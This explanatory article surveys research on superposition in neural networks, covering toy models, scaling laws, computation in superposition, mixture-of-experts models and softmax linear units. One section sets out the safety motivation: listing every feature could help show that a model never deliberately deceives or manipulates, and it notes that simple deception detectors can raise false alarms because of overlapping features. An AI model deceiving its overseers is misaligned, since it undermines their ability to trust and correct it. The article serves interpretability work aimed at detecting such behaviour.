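# Avoiding Superposition in Training or Decomposing It Afterwards: Two Strategies for Interpreting Neural Networks

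## Superposition and the three ways to deal with it

An artificial neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network computes, and mechanistic interpretability tries to do so part by part, much as an engineer takes apart an undocumented program. Neurons are the natural parts to start with, but in many networks, especially language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap. Researchers have responded in two main ways. Some train networks with less superposition or none, and others take an ordinary network and recover the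 overlapping properties after training.

### Neurons, features and layers

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which holds a list of numbers called activations. To compute the next layer, the network multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (a bias) to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one entry in the list after the network applies this function.

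A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "there is a curve here". The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the term to concepts that people understand would exclude too much, since a protein-folding model might detect a chemical regularity before any chemist does.

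A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described many such neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, including detectors for curves at a particular angle and for dog heads in any pose. They also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesized to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle feature that cats and cars share. A neuron with several unrelated meanings is polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make it harder to trace circuits, the subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out one behavior. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

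Features need not line up with individual neurons. Researchers usually work on the assumption that each feature has a direction in a layer's activation space, and that when several features are present, the network adds their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A monosemantic neuron is then the special case where a feature's direction runs along a single neuron's axis.

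Most language models today are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, while MLP layers work on each vector separately, projecting it to a wide layer of neurons, applying the nonlinear function and projecting the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the size of the stream at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, with each MLP layer typically holding four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. So by halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

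The dimensions of the residual stream are not neurons, and there is no reason to expect them to mean anything individually, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model with identical behavior. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. Superposition can occur in both the residual stream and MLP layers.

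### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and Hume's toy model makes the overlap small enough to draw. Its input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value anywhere between 0 and 1. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, squeezes the list into m numbers, h = Wx. The model then tries to rebuild the original list with the same matrix transposed, a bias b and a ReLU:

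x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to make the squared differences between x and x′ small, with each feature's error weighted by an importance the experimenters choose. Column i of W is the direction the model gives to feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions for features i and j, and it measures how much an active feature j adds to the reading of feature i. When i and j are different features, this is interference, and it is zero only if their directions are perpendicular.

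Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of differing importance with m = 2. When every feature was always present, the model represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

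The pentagon shows how this can work. The features are labeled A to E in order around it, and each has an arrow of length 1, so neighbors are 72° apart. If only A is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1. The readings of its neighbors B and E are each cos 72°, or 0.31, and those of C and D are each cos 144°, or −0.81. All four should be zero. Without the ReLU, their squares add up to 1.5, which is worse than the error of 1 that the model would make by not representing A at all. This is why a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU turns both readings of −0.81 into zero, which reduces the error to 0.19.

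A negative bias removes most of the remaining interference. A bias of −0.31 would eliminate the neighbors' readings but would also cut A's own reading to 0.69, so the model lengthens its arrows to compensate. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived the best compromise for the limit in which exactly one feature is active at a time: arrows of length 1.17 and a bias of −0.28. At full strength, A then reads 1.09 and its neighbors 0.14. The neighbors read exactly zero if A's strength is below about two thirds, but A itself also vanishes from the output if its strength is under about 0.2. By their loss formula, the average error per feature is about 5% of the error from ignoring the feature.

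All of this relies on features rarely being active together. The table compares A active alone with A and C active together, with each active feature at full strength. It shows the raw readings for arrows of length 1 and the output for the tuned arrows and bias.

| Feature | A alone, raw | A alone, output | A and C, raw | A and C, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
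| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.50 | 0 |

When A and C are both present, the output shows neither of them and instead shows B, which is absent. A and C each add a small error to B's reading, and together these errors exceed the bias, while A and C nearly cancel each other. If all five features are active at equal strength, the arrows sum to zero and the output is the same as for an empty input. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 2% of inputs and exactly one on about 20%. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon is useless.

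The arrangement also depends on how often each feature is active. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and made one of them rarer. The pentagon bent as the other arrows moved toward the rare feature. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution jumped to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. The researchers found such abrupt switches throughout the toy models.

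A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. A wide layer can therefore hold many extra features with much less overlap than the 0.31 found in two dimensions.

The squeezed list h in this model has no nonlinear function acting on it, so it has no neurons that could be polysemantic. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there, with ten features and five neurons, frequently active features each got their own neuron. As the features became sparser, some neurons came to represent several features, and in the sparsest settings every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. A weakness of this variant is that the model gains nothing from the extra ReLU and tends to learn ways around it. A further version, which had to compute absolute values and so needed the ReLU, also developed polysemantic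 neurons as the features became sparser.

The authors considered it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. There is some support for it, since real layers mix monosemantic neurons with polysemantic ones, and in InceptionV1 the polysemantic share rises with depth, as one would expect if deeper layers detect rarer features. These observations are consistent with superposition but don't show that it is the cause. The authors expected superposition itself to generalize but were much less sure about the pentagons and other regular shapes.

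### Why a complete list of features would matter for safety

The paper studied superposition in large part to find a way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, which, according to the paper, no established method could show. Testing can reveal bad behavior only on the inputs that someone thought to try. A complete list of the model's features would allow claims about every feature in the model, and so could help show that certain circuits do not exist anywhere in it. It might also reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for.

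Superposition makes such a list hard to produce. In a layer of monosemantic neurons, listing the features means listing the neurons, but in a layer with superposition, neurons don't correspond one-to-one with features, and the number of features is unknown. If researchers know all the feature directions, they can, with high probability, unfold the layer's activations into those of a larger imaginary layer with one neuron per feature. This relies on compressed sensing, which recovers long vectors of mostly zeros from a few measurements. Because listing the features makes this unfolding possible, Elhage and colleagues call any method that lets researchers list them a "solution to superposition."

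Superposition also makes simpler safety checks less reliable. One might collect examples of deceptive text, find their typical direction in the model's activations, and flag any new input whose activations point the same way. But when features overlap, an unrelated feature can point partly in that direction, as B does with A in the pentagon, and cause a false alarm.

A footnote in the paper limits this argument. A model that represents the world will have to represent its unpleasant parts, including deception, so we shouldn't hope to find that it has no "deceptive behavior" feature. A subtler and more useful claim would be that the features for deception take no part in certain circuits. Showing this requires understanding the connections between features as well as listing them. The list must also be close to complete, since a claim about every feature fails if the one that matters is missing.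 Features that occur together tend to get nearly perpendicular directions, so an analyst could often understand a model on one narrow kind of input without solving superposition. The paper cautions against this shortcut because safety claims have to hold on the full range of inputs and beyond it.

### The options set out in 2022

*Zoom In* had already named two possible remedies in 2020: "unfolding" a network so that its polysemantic neurons become pure features, or training networks that have no polysemantic neurons to begin with. The 2022 paper added a hybrid of the two. It suggested that all three would work on toy models but looked very difficult for large language models that had to stay competitive.

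The most direct option is to train models without superposition, which is one way to make a network interpretable by design. In the toy models, this only requires adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, λ‖h‖₁, to the training objective, though this raises the error. The toy models also switch abruptly into and out of superposition, which suggested that every model may have a regime with no superposition at all, so that training could eliminate the overlap rather than only shrink it. The expected difficulty was performance, because a network with a fixed number of neurons probably gains a great deal from superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* did not treat this as decisive, since the real limit on a model is computation, not its number of neurons, and designs that run only a fraction of their neurons on each input might have room for one neuron per feature.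 It added that even a weak model without superposition would be useful for research, because it would provide a known set of true features for checking other methods, which ordinary models lack.

Post-hoc decomposition leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't affect performance. Researchers take an ordinary trained network and look for an overcomplete dictionary, a set of directions larger than the layer's number of dimensions, such that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. They record the activations of m neurons on d inputs as a d × m matrix H, then look for a d × n matrix A and an n × m matrix B whose product reproduces H. A is mostly zeros and records which features are active on each input, while B contains the n feature directions.

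Elhage and colleagues expected nearly everything else to be harder. No one knows in advance how large n should be, whereas in a monosemantic model it is fixed by the number of neurons. The features found are "virtual neurons" that exist only in the analysis, not in the network itself. For a very large language model, H might have millions of columns and billions of rows, with a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer, and AI laboratories had built their engineering around training models, which is a different kind of job. Their last worry was that training pushes against superposition, because interference lowers the model's accuracy, whereas afterwards the overlap is fixed and no part of the objective reduces it.

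The hybrid option is to change the model only enough to make the dictionary easier to find later. One version trains the model to have less superposition, and the authors expected small reductions to be possible with almost no loss of performance. Another leaves the amount of superposition alone and changes the architecture so that finding the dictionary takes less computation. The authors gave the hybrid option one paragraph and didn't list its difficulties. It seems to share some difficulties with each of the other two options, since any change to the model may hurt performance and the dictionary still has to be found.

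## What a network gains from superposition

One question is whether a network can be trained without superposition, and another is how much capability it would lose. The loss depends on whether the network is compared with a superposition-using network that has the same number of neurons, the same number of parameters (weights and biases), or the same amount of arithmetic per input.

### Why rare features are cheap to share

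Elhage and colleagues found that adding an activation penalty during training can eliminate superposition in toy models, but the models then have a higher error. The penalty works because every stored feature adds to the activations, so it favors dropping the features that reduce the error least.

Two features and a single dimension are enough to show what the model gives up. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 when it is active. Errors on the first feature have weight 1, and errors on the second have weight I. The model can ignore one of the features, or it can store both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. With the biases at zero, the expected errors are:

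ignoring the second feature: I · p / 3

storing both: (1 + I) · p² / 6

If the model ignores a feature, its mean squared error when that feature is active is 1/3. If it stores both features, the ReLU recovers each one exactly when it is active alone. Errors arise only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6. If the features matter equally, the expected squared error from storing both is p times the error from ignoring one, or a twentieth as much for features present on 5% of inputs.

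One expression grows with p and the other with p², so the two curves cross, and the best arrangement changes abruptly at the crossing. When the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the curves cross at p = 0.18. Storing both features gives the lower error if they are rarer than that, and ignoring the second is better if they are more common. Tuning the biases would move this threshold somewhat. Elhage and colleagues trained models of this kind, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which each feature is active from 100% to 1%. The trained models also switched abruptly between arrangements, which the researchers call a phase change, by analogy with physics.

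Larger toy models go through many such switches. To track them, the researchers gave each feature a dimensionality, which is roughly the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature in the pentagon scores 2/5. The researchers then took a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions and made the features steadily rarer. The scores clustered at a few such fractions instead of falling smoothly.

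Where a switch happens depends on how rare and how important the features are, which are properties of the data, but developers can also influence it through training. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, did so with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. In a toy model with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, strong weight decay left the model representing about as many features as it had dimensions. When they reversed the technique, so that it pushed each feature's vector toward length 1, the model represented nearly all the features. Most features were either stored or dropped, with few in between, but the share stored changed smoothly with the amount of weight decay. So in a model with many features, superposition may shrink one feature at a time instead of vanishing at a single threshold.

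### Width and prediction error

Liu and colleagues controlled superposition to see how it affects scaling, the regular fall in a language model's loss (its prediction error) as the model grows. Their toy model resembles the one from 2022, except that all errors count equally and some features occur more often than others, as some words do. They gave it up to 10,240 features, varied its width m, and compared weak superposition with strong.

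With weak superposition, a model of width m stores roughly the m most common features, and its loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others. How fast the loss falls with width depends on how common the different features are. If the i-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, halving the loss takes a model 32 times as wide. With the other frequency patterns tested, the loss didn't follow a power law.

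With strong superposition, the model stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference. Geometry limits how small the interference can get. Among ν directions in m dimensions, where ν is larger than m, the greatest overlap between any two is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

which is close to 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. This held for all three of the frequency patterns they compared, although with very uneven frequencies (α above about 1.5) the loss falls faster. At equal width, the models with stronger superposition had the lower loss.

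Liu and colleagues tested this on real language models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They took its direction from the matrix that turns the final residual vector into a score for each token. In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the loss as a constant, for the part of language that no model can predict, plus a term that shrinks as a power of the width. The best-fitting exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

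This evidence supports the claim that language models use superposition more strongly than the claim that superposition explains their scaling. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, and for such data the toy model with weak superposition improves much more slowly with width than real models do. But the comparison doesn't include a language model retrained with less superposition, which would be the direct test. Tokens are also only a small part of what a model represents. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the loss due to processing in the layers scales. They also cite an earlier theory that derives a 1/m law from averaging noise, without superposition, though it applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need.

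If Liu and colleagues are right, removing superposition from the residual stream would require a much larger model. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a stream of 4,000 dimensions. Giving each token its own dimension would require a stream 12.5 times as wide, and so about 156 times as many weights in each layer. Features more abstract than tokens would need still more dimensions. Liu and colleagues instead recommend encouraging superposition, so that smaller models can match larger ones.

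### Computing with overlapping features

The toy models so far only store features and read them back. A network must also compute new features from old ones, for example "French text about cooking" from "French" and "cooking". Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) isolated this step in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They studied a single layer that receives m yes-or-no features, at most a few of which are true at once, and must compute for every pair whether both are true. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), equal to 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this solution needs 499,500 neurons.

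Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, again with a bias of −1, so that the neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are true. To find out whether A and B are both true, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both are true, all of these neurons fire. If only A is true, most of them stay silent, because each needs another true feature in its subset to fire and few features are true.

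When each input feature has its own neuron, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows faster, as m^(2/3) according to the paper's abstract and as √m according to a theorem in the body, both ignoring logarithmic factors. Both are far below the roughly m²/2 neurons of the obvious solution.

These results apply to very large m. In the proof for inputs with their own neurons, the width grows as log⁸ m. If all the constants are 1, the width drops below one neuron per pair only at around 10,000 features. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes all the pairs readable in a similar way. They take this as a sign that real networks may well compute this way. It also means that being able to read "A and B" from a layer's activations doesn't show that the network learned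 to compute it.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits on the savings when inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. They considered layers whose output features are each the AND of two inputs, and layers that only reorder their inputs. Their lower bound comes from counting these functions. The same architecture must be able to compute any of them, depending only on its weights, so the weights must hold enough information to specify which one. A million features, for example, can appear in 1,000,000! orders, and specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, so a square matrix would have to be at least about 1,520 neurons wide, however its features overlapped.

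In general, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters. With a fixed number of bits per weight, this requires at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that computes the ANDs without error using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters, provided that only a few inputs are active at once. This is close to the lower bound, so the construction can't be improved much. The lower bound also implies that a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whereas the number it can store grows exponentially with n.

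For this task, superposition saves many neurons but almost no parameters. A layer without superposition needs one neuron per AND, but each neuron has only two nonzero weights. Recording which two of the m inputs a neuron uses takes about 2 log₂ m bits. As long as there are at least as many outputs as inputs, the total number of bits is within a constant factor of Adler and Shavit's lower bound. The layer without superposition is much wider, so it needs much more memory and computation if the hardware stores every zero and multiplies by it. If the hardware could skip the zeros, most of that difference would disappear.

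These results show what a suitable set of weights could do. There is less evidence that training finds such weights, and one apparent example is probably not computation in superposition. In 2025 Braun and colleagues described a toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Its error was below 0.0833 per feature, the error of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an accident of the architecture. The model passed its inputs through a random matrix, which leaked a little of every input into the outputs of the others.

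Bhagat and colleagues showed that the model was equivalent to a single layer trained to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the leaks. When they set M to zero, the model no longer beat the simple network on sparse inputs. A model trained with the leaks and then trained further without them immediately returned to the simple network's error. Larger leaks gave a larger advantage, up to a point. A random M also worked, and the neurons mostly aligned with the 50 strongest directions of M, so the model's advantage apparently came from predicting the leaks. The "probably" in the title is fair, because a solution built from M alone beat the simple network but didn't match the trained model.

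The theorems don't depend on this example, and work on them continues. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derived sharp thresholds for reading every pairwise AND from features stored in random directions. For a million features with 20 active at a time, their formulas give a width of about 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions, depending on whether the biases are optimized and how strictly errors are counted. These figures apply only to the stored vector, since each AND still has its own output neuron.

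The example does matter for the claim that ordinary training produces computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of the pairwise-AND task, argues that the 2022 toy models, including the one that computes absolute values, are weak evidence for this claim because their computation is largely trivial. Their hidden layers are also narrower than their inputs, which makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from other ways of fitting a calculation into fewer neurons. Adler and Shavit mention another positive case, in which later work by Adler and others found that small networks trained in the ordinary way developed one of the mechanisms in Adler and Shavit's construction, which routes inputs through overlapping groups of neurons.

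### Operations instead of neurons

According to a 2022 argument, computation, rather than the number of neurons, limits a model. Ordinary layers waste computation because they compute every neuron for every token, even when none of the neuron's features is present. If five features each occur on 1% of tokens, giving each its own neuron in a dense layer takes five times as much arithmetic as having them share one. If neurons ran only when one of their features was present, a shared neuron would run on about 5% of tokens and five separate neurons would run on 1% each. The total arithmetic would be about the same, and the separate neurons would avoid interference, but they would still take five times as much memory.

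Mixture-of-experts models choose which groups of neurons to run, though no common architecture chooses neurons individually. These models replace a transformer's MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert, runs only the few with the highest scores, and sums their outputs, weighted by the scores. If the 2022 argument is right, such models should have less superposition in their neurons than dense models do. Choosing experts wouldn't remove superposition from the residual stream, because all the experts read from it and write to it.

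Choosing neurons in groups is a serious restriction. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) showed in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that a toy mixture of experts can in principle avoid superposition entirely if it has one expert for every combination of features that might occur together. With 100 features, five active at a time and one expert running per input, this would take about 75 million experts. A practical model has far fewer, so each expert has to handle many combinations.

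Chaudhari and colleagues then trained toy models, replacing the single weight matrix of the 2022 setup with several smaller ones and a router. With 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total, the dense model packed the most features into each dimension. The mixtures of 4, 10 and 20 experts stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. Features in different experts can't interfere with one another, because the router never mixes their directions.

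The dense model nevertheless had a lower error at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts increased. All the models had the same number of parameters, but on each input the dense model used all 20 dimensions and the mixtures used only 4 or 5, so this comparison doesn't test the operations argument. In separate experiments with two or three features, Chaudhari and colleagues kept the size of the running expert fixed and increased the number of experts. The average error fell, which is consistent with the operations argument, but the larger models also had more parameters. The abstract suggests that these networks may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". That fits the results for a fixed expert size but not those for a fixed number of parameters.

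Other results from the same paper give less reason to expect that routing alone will remove superposition. When all features were equally important, the experts stored all of them in superposition. In 100 models with 100 features and ten experts each, starting from ordinary random weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature free of overlap. Transitions were also mostly gradual, unlike the sharp switches in the dense toy models, so a developer can't count on a clear threshold beyond which superposition is gone. These models apply no nonlinearity to the hidden dimensions, so less superposition doesn't mean that each feature lines up with a neuron.

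### Measurements in real mixture-of-experts models

Some researchers have designed expert layers for interpretability, but ordinary mixture-of-experts language models can be used to test whether routing alone makes a network easier to interpret. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared 12 models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense, on 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect it from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. If a probe using one neuron does almost as well as a probe using 64, that neuron is probably dedicated mostly to the concept.

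In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often came close to the best score, while single neurons in dense models often did poorly. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, did better than the dense OLMo, which uses all 7 billion. Models with sparser routing also tended to have cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

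The method favors the mixture-of-experts models, though. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues picked the best layer and, within it, the best expert, so these models offered many more candidates. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it. They did this to measure the representation inside the expert, but this meant the router had already done part of the sorting. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert are examples of the concept, a probe that labels every token as an example scores 0.95 out of 1 on their measure, unless someone rebalances the examples. The trend with sparser routing could come partly from the same effect, since a router with more experts can sort tokens more finely.

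In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found something that resembles superposition in whole experts rather than neurons. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few dictionary directions, to identify the 20 features that best predict whether the router will choose each expert. They then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if it handled one subject, and into about 16.6 if the router assigned features at random. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

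Experts are more coherent than chance, but each handles many unrelated things. Lasy and colleagues suggest that, as in the toy models, this happens because unrelated features are rarely active together and so interfere little. Training also typically rewards the router for using all experts equally, which can spread one subject over several of them.

The two findings are compatible, because an expert can receive tokens on unrelated subjects and still have separate neurons for each subject. But *RouterInterp* is evidence against a further claim by Herbst and colleagues, that one can interpret each expert as a unit with one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, without examining its neurons. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) similarly reports that in the deeper layers of pretrained models, unrelated inputs activate nearly the same experts.

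Measurements of this kind can also overstate how much superposition there is to remove. Neurons can have several meanings without superposition, and some that seem to have several may have only one. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) presents evidence that most neurons that fire for both senses of a word like "bank" respond to the word itself, whichever sense it has, and that only a small remainder reflect superposition.

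## Softmax linear units and the return of superposition through normalization

Shortly before the toy models appeared, researchers tried the first remedy, training with less superposition, on full-size language models. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic changed one function in the MLP layers of transformers so that features would tend to line up with single neurons. They trained models of up to about 50 billion parameters. The neurons became easier to understand and performance hardly changed, but the researchers came to suspect that much of the superposition had survived in activations too small to notice.

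### How SoLU favors features on a single neuron

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x, so a GeLU neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer. The result is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

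SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Softmax takes the exponential of each neuron's input and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so each neuron gets a share of a fixed total of 1. A softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by its share to get the neuron's output.

The paper's first example has four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1). Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) about 2.7, the softmax gives the two strong neurons shares of about 48% each and the two weak ones about 2% each. Multiplying each input by its share gives outputs of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which the paper rounds to (2, 0, 2, 0). This raises the ratio of strong to weak values from 4 in the inputs to about 80 in the outputs.

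A feature on one neuron, with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), gives that neuron a share of 95% and an output of 3.8. A feature spread over four neurons, with inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), gives each neuron a share of 25% and an output of 0.25. The length of the first vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) falls only from 4 to 3.8, while the length of the second falls from 2 to 0.5. A feature spread evenly over k neurons keeps at most 1/k of its length, whereas a strong enough feature on one neuron keeps nearly all of it. A feature therefore has the largest effect on later layers if training places it on a single neuron.

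SoLU's output also grows faster than its input. In a layer of eight neurons where only one has a nonzero input, an input of 2 gives an output of 1.0 and an input of 4 gives 3.5. SoLU therefore shrinks small inputs caused by interference relative to strong signals.

### The cost of SoLU and the LayerNorm fix

SoLU alone made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. One would expect this loss if superposition is useful and SoLU was removing it.

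Elhage and colleagues then found that adding a layer normalization, or LayerNorm, directly after the SoLU recovered the performance. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a list of numbers from each entry and divides the result by the list's standard deviation, then usually applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Transformers already use it elsewhere to keep activations at a steady size.

With the extra LayerNorm, SoLU models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters all performed like baseline models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. The difference in loss was usually about 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with a total loss of 1.6 to 3. The largest SoLU model performed like a baseline 1.01 times its size. On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, the two kinds of model mostly scored alike, though SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and the baseline at TriviaQA,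 a trivia test. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%, and no settings were tuned for it. By these measures, the interpretability tax (the extra resources needed to make an interpretable model as capable as an ordinary one) was close to zero.

### What the raters found

To measure interpretability, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU and baseline models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, drawing 60 neurons from each of the ten models. For each neuron, a rater spent one to two minutes looking for a pattern in about 20 text passages on which the neuron fired strongly, with the activations highlighted. The rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The raters were among the paper's authors, but they didn't know which model a neuron came from.

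In the models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were marked as interpretable, compared with about 35% of baseline neurons. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 42% and 33%, or 25 and 20 neurons out of 60. That difference is about 9 percentage points, the same as its standard error, so the experiment can't show whether SoLU helped at this size. The gap in the smaller models is much more reliable because it is nearly three times its standard error and appeared at all four sizes.

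"Softmax Linear Units" offers two explanations for the weaker result. Neurons in a very large model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize, or SoLU may work less well in very deep models. The researchers also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the other two models of that size, so some of the improvement came from the normalization.

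One of the three raters judged only about 20% of baseline neurons interpretable, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of SoLU neurons. The stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations.

SoLU also helped the researchers understand the first MLP layer, where they had made almost no progress in ordinary models. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and, in the middle layers, a neuron for numbers that count people. In the one-layer model, they could check their interpretation of a neuron against its effect on the output. For example, one neuron fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Its weights made mixed-case fragments more likely and common English words less likely, which supports the interpretation independently of the text that activates the neuron.

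For most neurons, the evidence consisted only of the examples that activated them most strongly, and the authors later became more pessimistic about this measure. In a note added to the paper, they explain that such examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning *when it fires strongly*. They had hoped that neurons that passed this test would usually have one meaning at weaker activations too, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make the strong activations clean. They now consider the measure a poor guide for choosing architectures. The raters also saw few cases where the supposed pattern appeared but the neuron did not fire, so a neuron labeled "music" might fire for only some kinds of music.

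### How normalization undoes the suppression

Weak activations matter especially here because LayerNorm can make them large again. The table shows this for a layer of eight neurons, omitting the learned scale and offset.

| Inputs | After SoLU | Length after SoLU | After LayerNorm | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 on neuron 1, 0 elsewhere | 3.5 | 2.65 on neuron 1, −0.38 elsewhere | √8 |
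| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.18 on neurons 1–4, 0 elsewhere | 0.37 | 1 on neurons 1–4, −1 elsewhere | √8 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 3.2 on neuron 1, 0.04 on neurons 5–8, 0 elsewhere | 3.2 | 2.65 on neuron 1, −0.36 on neurons 5–8, −0.40 elsewhere | √8 |

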